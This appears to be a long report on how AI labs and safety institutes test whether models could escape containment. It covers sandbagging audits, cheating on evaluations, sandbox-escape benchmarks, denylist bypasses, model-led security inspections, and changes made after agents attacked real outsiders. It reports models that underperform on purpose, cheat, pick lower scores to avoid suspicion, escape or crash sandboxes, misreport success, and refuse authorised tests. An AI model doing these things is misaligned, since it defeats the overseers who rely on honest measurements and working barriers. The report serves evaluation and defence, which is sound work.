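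A single long attempt is fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100 each. Running many tasks many times is what gets expensive. AISI has released a tool called optstop to help reduce this expense. It continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough.

Irregular proposed measuring whether an attack is affordable by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. A barrier that stops 95% of attempts would therefore be a poor defence against anyone with a few hundred dollars and the freedom to keep trying. As the token budget per attempt grows, cost per success falls at first, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly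 prolong runs that would fail anyway. An attacker gets the best value at the low point, but that budget may be well below the one at which the agent performs best.

AISI's broader follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, reports some results as an 80% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes four times out of five. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most advanced models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. The fitted trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a test with a low token limit can understate the rate of progress as well as current ability.

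A low token limit first hides an agent's ability to do the hardest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An attack simulation called *The Last Ones* would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra compute than older ones. A fixed limit therefore tends to understate the ability of the models whose containment matters most.

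The gains were uneven on tasks other than hacking. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared the usual published budget with a larger one on each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
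| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's broader study reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks, but it measures from a baseline of 1 million tokens. HealthBench scores, however, hardly improved even with a budget hundreds of times larger. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. An agent trying to get past a barrier can check its work in this way. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

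If results are still rising when a test stops, the score is only a lower limit on what the system can do. Outside partners' tests of whether Mythos Preview could escape a well-maintained sandbox ended while results were still rising. Evaluators should give the agent at least the budget it will have in use. That budget may be large, since the models in Anthropic's four incidents worked for up to 34 hours.

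### Training a copy and removing safeguards

Some abilities don't appear however long the model works or however well the evaluators phrase the request. Evaluators can then fine-tune a separate copy, training it further on examples of the task. This can bring out a skill that the original model has but doesn't use. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a training service, as well as good examples, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. It can also teach the copy something new, in which case the result overstates what the original could do. The result is still relevant if anyone else could obtain the model and train it in the same way.

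Safeguards-off testing removes the public version's misuse filters. With the filters on, one may block a dangerous step and evaluators may conclude that the model couldn't have taken it. The tests also reflect how some people use the models. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security users access to general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level cyber guardrails. The method is simple for a developer, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation. In both cases, the test runs without one of its usual protections.

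A model can still refuse requests after its filters are removed, because its refusals come from training. Developers therefore sometimes make a "helpful-only" version with that training removed or reduced. Anthropic tested such a version of Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It attempted the side task no more often than the original model and succeeded no more often. Refusals were therefore unlikely to be lowering the original model's score, but the model could still have been underperforming for some other reason.

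### Asking a cooperative system for its best

Much of this is easier when the system is compliant, because evaluators can tell it that they want to know the limits of its ability and ask it to try as hard as it can. They don't have to trick it into an attack or work around a refusal, and they can ask it which tools would help.

Evaluators cannot treat a system's cooperation as proof that it did its best. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and a system that did it well would accept the task, work on it for a plausible time and fail. It would appear to have followed its instructions unless someone discovered that it could have succeeded.

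If a system shows less ability than it has, and engineers build a barrier to match what it showed, the barrier will be too weak. The system's good behaviour would also be false in that case, so both protections would fail together. Evaluators therefore need some evidence of the system's ability that doesn't depend on its honesty.

### AISI's auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could find such evidence. Researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

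Two of the five models underperformed unless their input contained a password, which let the red team confirm that they still had the ability. One of them, Cedar, underperformed on a wide range of tests, and the other, Oak, only on capture-the-flag tasks. The red team had trained both to imitate a weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. The other three models were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the red team hoped would arouse suspicion. The third, Yew, was a small, ordinary model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing.

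In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance that each honest model was sandbagging above 90%, and concluded that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and dropped its accusation against one honest model, but lost confidence in its correct judgement of Oak. It finished with two of the five right, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

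The researchers assessed ten methods altogether. They tried sandbagging probes, fuzzing and sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

| Method | What the evaluators do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Look for suspicious mistakes in the model's work | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Prompting | Try many instructions and look for unusual gains | Unreliable, because honest models gained too |
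| User persona attacks | Have the model write the user's messages, in case it gives itself away | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | Look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | Picked out Cedar, but the odd habits caused false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes | Look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the same way | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing | Add random noise to the weights and see whether scores rise | Small, inconsistent gains |
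| Sparse autoencoders | Split internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have settled the matter |
| Training on the same task | Train the model on one correct example | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but some honest models improved too |
| Training on a different task | Train on one test and measure the effect on another | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
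| Anti-refusal training | Train the model to comply with harmful requests | No gains |

Training on a single correct example was the most successful method. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's capture-the-flag tasks. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. The method was less effective at identifying sandbaggers, because some honest models also improved.

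This weakness matters less for containment than for accusing a model of sandbagging. An evaluator making that accusation has to know why the model's score rose, but an engineer deciding how strong a barrier must be can plan for the higher score whatever the cause. The exception is when training merely teaches the answer. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one example, but the opponent in that test always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves.

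The game was harder than real evaluations in one respect, because the red team had trained the underperformance directly into the models, which therefore did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out for itself when and how to underperform might give itself away. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons for holding back, which could do well on tasks it recognised as training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Both sandbagging models also came from the same base model, so the success of one-example training is encouraging but far from a guarantee.

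### Sandbagging in a current model

In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. It worried most about tests of covert ability, such as SHADE-Arena, because a misaligned model could easily see an advantage in appearing bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic thought sandbagging on these tests was unlikely, partly because scores rose plausibly from one model to the next. Mythos Preview succeeded on SHADE-Arena about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, compared with almost zero for earlier models. Anthropic doubted that the model could imitate such a trend without showing any sign of it in its reasoning.

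The auditing game weakens this argument somewhat, since Cedar imitated a weaker model so well that the blue team trusted it. But the red team had trained Cedar to do this, and nobody is known to have trained Mythos Preview that way. Two other results fit the argument less well. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret and at taking an action at a chosen low rate. In one AI research test, it had several submissions with unfairly high scores and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its tests, though less confident than for previous models.

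Anthropic did no task-specific fine-tuning on the tests of covert ability. Training a model against a monitor could make it better at hiding, and the test would then overstate the ability it had before. Instead, Anthropic made its conclusions depend less on the scores by assuming that the model might be able to do everything the six routes to serious harm required, given enough compute, no monitoring and repeated attempts. It relied only on evidence that the model couldn't do these things reliably and in secret. Engineers can do the same with a barrier, assuming that the system has any ability the tests can't rule out. But unreliability offers protection only if someone notices the failed attempts and responds.

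Outside evaluators can also look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the model writing down what it is doing and on the developer answering accurately.

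### Scores that are too high

Evaluators can also overestimate a system if it cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. For example, a model that looks up the answer to a hacking challenge appears to have a skill it may not have. All five models in the study tried to cheat in some runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often than weaker ones.

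AISI used an automated monitor to read each run's reasoning and actions, and checked the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand. Asking the models was unreliable because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review the transcripts, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This assurance is reasonable, but it can't cover cheating that nobody noticed.

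Cheating can leave evaluators with almost no usable estimate. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% chance of success, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. When METR counted the cheating runs as failures, the horizon was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours, beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

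Containment evaluators should keep runs in which the model cheats, even though these count as failures for most purposes, because cheating may demonstrate the ability being evaluated. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Evaluators can learn a good deal from this run about how the model might attack a barrier, though it is no evidence that the model could have solved the challenge. They can record two results for such a run, one for the assigned task and one for what the model managed to do outside it.

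A compliant system should cause less of this trouble, but it can still innocently score too high, for example if someone has left the answer in a file that it has permission to read. For containment, overestimating a system is usually the less serious mistake, since it leads engineers to build a stronger barrier than they need. But an inflated score can also leave an ability untested. An agent that finds the answer in a file has no reason to attempt the attack, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it could have carried it out.

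## How is the boundary itself tested?

An estimate of a system's best performance helps engineers decide how strong an attacker to plan for. To find out whether a particular barrier would stop that attacker, they have to attack the barrier. In this practice, called red-teaming, a person or program plays the adversary and tries to get past a defence so that its owners can repair the gaps.

To test a boundary, testers assume that a determined adversary is already inside the sandbox, even if the system they plan to run there has always complied. They set *p*, the chance that the agent pushes against the boundary, to one and measure only *h*, the chance that the boundary gives way. The system's good behaviour therefore has no effect on the result. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned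 model can take a dangerous action if nothing around it limits what it can do.

### Choosing the attacker and defining a breach

An agent has to run code to do its job, so testers give the attacker the real agent's command line, permissions and network access from the start. An attacker with fewer permissions than the agent would make the barrier look stronger than it is, while one with more might find gaps that the agent could never use. Testers also choose how much to tell the attacker about the barrier. An attacker with the configuration files can look up weak points that it would otherwise have to search for.

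Attackers can also start from outside. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, which Rashidi describes, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor by attacking them through material an agent would read in ordinary work, such as a web page or a code repository. An agent with such a vulnerability may do nothing wrong and still give an attacker a way in.

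The contest counted an attack as a breach only if it crossed a security boundary during ordinary use. Persuading a model to write something forbidden didn't qualify, and neither did an attack that needed the agent's protections switched off. Other tests count reading or changing files outside the sandbox, or sending data out, as breaches. A barrier can block one of these and allow another, so testers who report that a sandbox held need to specify what would have counted as failure. They also need evidence that doesn't depend on the attacker's own account. In one benchmark, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that researchers checked for such claims.

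The attacker may be a person, a script or a model. People can follow up a hunch, but they are expensive and can't repeat an attack hundreds of times under identical conditions. A script can, but it tries only what its author thought of. A model instructed to break out is more flexible than a script, cheaper than a person, and the closest match to the system that engineers want to contain. ShellSieve, a study in Rashidi's survey, shows the advantage of scale. It collected 1,709 denylists (lists of commands that an agent may not run), had a language model propose ways around them, and tried the proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

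### SandboxEscapeBench

The most detailed public test of this kind is SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford released in March 2026. It tests containers, a common type of sandbox. A container gives a program its own files and settings but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel and is usually harder to escape.

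To make the test safe, the researchers put the model's container inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. The flag is a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that reads the flag has escaped from the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the computer that runs the test.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* describes 18 scenarios, each with a weakness the researchers planted. Four involve orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight involve the runtime, which starts each container and applies its settings, and six involve the kernel. The weaknesses include careless configurations, excessive privileges and published software flaws that a careful operator would have patched. The researchers left out hardware flaws, flaws in the applications run inside containers, attacks on the virtual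 machine and attempts to persuade staff. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* adds that the institute keeps a separate set of scenarios private for its own evaluations.

The prompt tells the model that it is helping an ethical security company, that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present. The model has a command line and internet access but no search tool. In most scenarios it also has full administrator rights inside the container. Nobody monitors the attack, so the model doesn't need to be stealthy.

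A security expert rated the difficulty of each scenario from 1 to 5, and two others, working independently, largely agreed. The easiest would take a specialist less than ten minutes, and the hardest would take one to two hours. Each model had five attempts at each scenario. The nine original models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the four added later, marked with an asterisk, could use up to 100 million.

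| Model | Level 1 (3 scenarios) | Level 2 (3) | Level 3 (7) | Level 4 (2) | Level 5 (3) | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview* | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro* | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Opus 4.6* | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5* | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
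| Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 53% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The total for Opus 4.5 varies between 49% and 56% in different parts of the paper, partly because technical errors interrupted some of its runs.

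The larger models nearly always escaped at the two easiest levels. These scenarios resemble mistakes people make when they build prototypes or test software in a hurry, so most operators should worry about them first. The paper recommends treating an ordinary container as insufficient by default. It also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine should be the minimum, with containers inside it as a further restriction.

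Progress at the harder levels was fast. Mythos Preview, announced less than five months after the release of Opus 4.5, escaped at least once in every scenario. The newer models' larger budget explains only part of the improvement, because Mythos Preview finished 16 percentage points ahead of the next-best model with the same budget. The published results don't include later models such as Mythos 5. The public scenarios could hardly measure how much better these are, since Mythos Preview had already solved all of them.

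For the original models, success rose with the token budget in much the same way as on AISI's other hacking tasks. Many of their attempts cost about $1, so an attacker could afford a large number. In some scenarios, every successful attempt used roughly the same number of tokens, which suggests that an attacker needs one long attempt. In others, the successful attempts varied widely in length, so several short ones might work better. Testers who don't know which kind of weakness a barrier has should try both approaches.

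The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that identified the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint made both models much faster. With more tokens, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but hardly helped GPT-5, perhaps because it led that model to stop exploring too early. Keeping a configuration secret may therefore delay an attacker, but it's a poor substitute for fixing the flaw.

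### Attackers that give up, break the sandbox or take another way out

GPT-5.2 did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but based on their transcripts, refusals and early stopping may also explain the result. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and about 46% of its runs contained a refusal, often with a request for proof of authorisation. In 92% of its failures, it stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens, while Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

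If unwillingness explains much of the gap, GPT-5.2's score understates its ability. This matters particularly for compliant systems, because a model that is careful about authorisation may also not attack with full effort. When the barrier holds, a tester has to check the transcripts to find out whether the model was still trying.

The newer models' failures had a different cause. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped working, typically because the model had run a destructive attack. Seven of these failures were among its ten attempts at level 4, so its 30% score there is weak evidence of whether it had the skill to escape. Sandbox failures also affected about half to two-thirds of the other newer models' failed attempts.

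The researchers count a crash as a failure to escape because, in real use, it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. This is reasonable for measuring the ability to steal a file, but some crashes look more like partial breaches when judging the barrier. In 18 cases the whole virtual machine stopped responding, so a program confined to the container had disabled the machine outside it. Anyone else using that machine would have lost access to their work.

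While building the benchmark, the researchers also found four solutions they hadn't intended. Two used default login credentials the researchers had left in the virtual machine, so the model could read the flag without defeating the container. In the other two, the model used a different flaw in the same old kernel from the one under test. The researchers closed these paths and checked the transcripts of successful escapes for others. These solutions spoil a score meant to measure one particular skill, but a real operator would want to know about them, because people who knew a lot about security built the sandbox and overlooked the gaps.

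### What a score means

The researchers had planted a weakness in every sandbox, so Mythos Preview's 84% success rate doesn't mean that it would escape from 84% of real ones. According to AISI, every successful breakout in the original tests used a flaw that was already public. To estimate the risk from such flaws, an operator also needs to know how common they are. If 10% of an organisation's sandboxes had one, and the agent had an 84% chance of exploiting it, the agent would escape from about 8% of all the sandboxes with one attempt at each. The risk from known flaws may be close to zero in a well-maintained sandbox, and the score provides almost no information about the risk from unknown ones.

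Failure is hard to interpret too. When a model fails all five attempts at a scenario, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0 to 43%. The model may also lack a skill or tool that another attacker would have. The researchers used a simple agent and think better scaffolding might improve the results.

*SandboxBench*, part of the open-source Inspect Evals collection of AI tests, has 15 challenges. The agent tries to escape from a container in eight of them, send data past a network filter in three, and find hidden passwords and keys in four. An escape counts only if the agent changes a file on the host, which is stricter than SandboxEscapeBench, where reading a file is enough. One of the eight containers has default settings and no deliberate flaw, so an agent could escape it only by finding a weakness nobody had planted.

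The published results cover only older models. With hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges, including all three that involved sending data out, but it didn't escape from the default container. On the seven escape challenges with planted flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini each passed the same five, so even a weak model can exploit the most basic flaws. At least two of Gemini's failures occurred because the test environment lacked software or a service the attack needed, so they don't show that a barrier worked.

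Operators can also run SandboxBench against their own sandbox. According to its documentation, a result of "contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the attack or that the agent never attempted it properly. Operators will find little research to help them choose between isolation designs. Rashidi found that researchers test these designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark.

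### Using a model as an inspector

Benchmarks with planted flaws measure the attacker's skill. To look for real flaws, an operator can have a capable model search the operator's own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several advanced models to search a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy was separate from the working platform and held no real data. Staff assumed an attacker who had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to gain more privileges, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

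AISI tried three methods. In one, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. This method was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Some were about deliberate design choices, and others about flaws that another part of the code already prevented. Only the most experienced engineers could sort them out, so this method took the most human time.

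The other two methods tested flaws on the running system. In one, an agent worked alone, and in the other, a security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand. Both found the same misconfiguration, which let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens.

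The exercise also tested the platform's alarms. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing the autonomous agent did. More advanced monitoring detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use credentials. SandboxEscapeBench does not test alarms, since it assumes that nobody is watching. An operator who relies on catching failed attempts needs to know how many the alarms would miss.

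An earlier study, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026), looked for information that had leaked into a sandbox. Researchers placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in the sandbox and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, its only network access was an internal connection to language models. The agent used details left in the environment to identify AISI and work out the full name of an employee. It also learned the cloud provider, part of the internal architecture and, from a list of more than a thousand model names, the timeline of some of AISI's research.

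After each round, AISI tried to remove the clues, and the agent repeatedly found more inventive ways to recover the same information. In the first round, the information was already inside the sandbox, so no barrier had to fail, and a test only for escapes would have missed the problem. The details matter because an attacker could use them to find weak points, and an agent with internet access could include them in its requests to outside services. The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, which could affect how it behaves. Removing more detail may not solve this, since AISI notes that an unusually empty environment also suggests a test.

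Thoroughness is a source of risk in a compliant system, but these studies used it to help the operator. The agents kept looking after they had exhausted the obvious places, and the results were useful because nobody had told them exactly what to find. Like Lampson's list of channels, an inspection by a persistent agent can't be complete, but it can find channels that the designers hadn't considered.

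OpenAI applied the approach on a larger scale after its July breach. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company strengthened the containment around its internal training and evaluation and attacked it with its strongest models. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks meant to be isolated. These are more worrying than the SandboxEscapeBench results, because OpenAI was testing defences it had built to withstand attack. They also make it less reassuring that Mythos Preview failed to find a new way out of a well-maintained sandbox earlier in the year.

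### One configuration at one time

A boundary test covers only the configuration that the testers attacked, at the time they attacked it. An engineer who later opens a network connection or adds a tool may create a new gap, as the misconfigurations behind Anthropic's incidents illustrate. A new model may also get through a barrier that hasn't changed. In SandboxEscapeBench, the original models had almost no success in the level 5 scenarios, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts.

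A test can also confirm that a barrier works as configured even when the configuration is wrong. AISI published its misconfiguration study on 7 July 2026, less than three weeks before its agents began to act against real people and organisations. Virtual machines isolated those agents from the rest of AISI's infrastructure, but the agents reached outsiders through an internet connection that staff had opened on purpose. An inspector looking for ways to gain extra privileges would have had no reason to report that connection.

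Rashidi found a similar gap in the research. Every enforcement mechanism in the survey relies on an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in writing the policy. Testers can partly correct for this by giving the inspector a list of the systems the agent needs for its task and asking it to report everything else the agent can reach, including connections that someone opened deliberately.

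Inspection by a model can also miss things. Anthropic's July search for incidents missed some records, including the one for the fourth incident, because it relied on an AI agent to find the runs with internet access.

If the inspector and the contained agent are the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, which is slightly reassuring. But a flaw that the model rarely notices can still matter when many copies are running. Suppose each run has an independent 1% chance of finding a certain gap. Ten inspection runs would miss it about 90% of the time, while a thousand later runs that probed the boundary would almost certainly find it. A different model, or a person, might also notice it immediately. Using several models alongside human experts, as AISI did, is therefore better than relying on one inspector. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing.

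An inspector might also find a gap and fail to report it, carelessly or, in the worst case, deliberately. Testers can check for carelessness by planting a few flaws and counting how many the inspector reports. If it reports nine out of ten, it probably finds most flaws of that type. The count is much weaker evidence about deliberate concealment, because a model that recognised the planted flaws could report those and keep quiet about the rest.

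## How should a dangerous-capability test be run?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network. To find the limits of that ability, testers make the setting realistic and remove the model's safeguards. Both steps make the test more dangerous, because the model gets tools and connections it could use against real people, with less to stop it.

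The tests ran without the misuse filters that ship with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since found that these filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. But with the filters on, the tests could have understated what the models were able to do.

Testers therefore have to replace the protection they remove with safeguards outside the model. After its own incident, UK AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Testers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance how far it could get. AISI admitted that in several cases its agents' attacks had failed only narrowly, because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

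### Changes after the summer's incidents

AISI and Anthropic both paused their riskiest tests and changed them before restarting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When the configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the models. AISI made three commitments in August, on internet access, monitoring and test design, and reported on 1 October that it had carried them out.

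| Failure | Change | Announced by |
|---|---|---|
| AISI gave agents a broad internet connection by default | Staff must justify internet access, and finer controls limit what agents can reach | UK AISI |
| A misconfiguration left Anthropic's models online | Tests have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation | Anthropic |
| Nobody was watching for out-of-scope actions | Monitors check runs as they happen and can intervene | Both |
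| Some tasks were impossible, or appeared to be | Testers check that each task has a solution | Both |
| Prompts did not state the scope | Every prompt says which targets, actions and connections the task allows | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in a sealed sandbox | Anthropic moves high-risk tests to stronger isolation and has its own models try to escape | Anthropic |

Several layers can be much safer than one. If three layers each fail one time in 20, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000 times. But one mistake can defeat several layers. If testers unknowingly list a real company's server as a target, the prompt will include an instruction to attack it and the monitor will treat the attack as permitted.

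Both organisations restarted in stages. AISI stopped all its related evaluations on the day it discovered the incident, and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. By 1 October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had finished a first phase of security work and could resume most evaluations. Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, until the new measures were in place.

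Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Models run code in sandboxes during training too, but monitoring them there could teach them to avoid detection if the monitor's interventions affect their reward. Anthropic therefore modified the monitor so as not to encourage this.

Much of the work was unfinished when the two organisations reported on it. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated monitor. A scan of its recent internal evaluations had found no model breaking out of its sandbox software. Models had used various misconfigurations, which staff were still fixing, but had not compromised anything outside. Anthropic was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. AISI described its changes as one phase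 of continuing work, and had promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### Watching a run while it happens

AISI's agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July, but the security alert came only on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the test could have helped much earlier. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. A monitor that ended each run straight after its first unsanctioned action would have limited the total to at most ten, and one that recognised and blocked such actions before they took effect would have prevented all of them.

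Anthropic's new monitor for internal tests looks for aggressive attempts to probe or leave the sandbox, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but the company already knew what that behaviour looked like, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch.

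A monitor that ends runs can also interfere with the measurement. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its incident. Suppose an equally long run is harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. The chance that the run reaches its end is then

(1 − 0.001)^1,900 ≈ 0.15

so the monitor would cut short about 85% of harmless runs of that length. To let 95% of them finish, it could make only about one mistake in 37,000 actions. Testers can have a person review each alarm and resume the run if it was false, but someone then has to be available for a test that may last 34 hours.

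Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor because an attack on the simulated target can look just like an attack on a real server. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to tell the monitor the scope of the exercise and have it check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The reasoning may become less useful for monitoring over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

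### Tasks that may have no solution

An agent that can't finish a task as intended will often look for another way, which may be out of scope. UK AISI now checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended route works. Anthropic asks partners to confirm, before a run, that each challenge can be solved in principle.

These checks should catch errors like AISI's misconfigured prompts, but they would have missed the problem in two of Anthropic's four incidents. The early version of Opus 4.6 and the internal research model each had a working target when they started and lost it during the run. Testers also need to check throughout a run that the target is still available, and stop the run if it isn't.

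Some useful tests are built without an intended solution. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working autonomously, compromised Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network. AISI had not planted a path for attackers to find. This makes the test more like an attack on a real network, but testers have no prepared solution they can use to confirm that the task is possible.

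In a dangerous-capability test, testers could tell the model that there may be no solution and that it can stop without penalty. Similar permission worked in Anthropic's re-runs with its internal research model. But the model may then stop before it reaches the limit of its ability, so testers could ask it to keep trying within its scope until it has used its token budget and, if it still has no solution, to say so.

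### Why instructions still matter

A sentence in a prompt cannot block a network connection, so testers should plan for an agent that ignores it. But the wording still affects what the agent does and how much testers can learn from its behaviour. Anthropic tells partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

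The difference matters if someone has left a connection open by mistake. The claim is then false, and an agent that finds a working website may conclude that the site is part of a simulation. The instruction still applies whether the site is real or simulated.

An explicit instruction to stay off the internet also makes the agent's behaviour easier to interpret. If an agent attacks the site after reading the false claim, evaluators have to work out what it believed, which Anthropic's long investigation of Mythos 5 could not completely settle. If the agent was instead told to stay off the internet and knowingly used it, it disobeyed. Evaluators might still want to know why, but they would not have to decide whether it had permission.

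Telling the model the truth about its environment may reveal that the work is a test. This matters less in a capability test than in a provocation test, because evaluators want to see the model's best performance rather than its ordinary conduct. A model inclined to sandbag is an exception, because it could underperform only when tested. Clear instructions can also make a model behave better than it would for a user who forgot to include them. Evaluators can study that case by omitting the instructions in a simulation with no connection to real systems.

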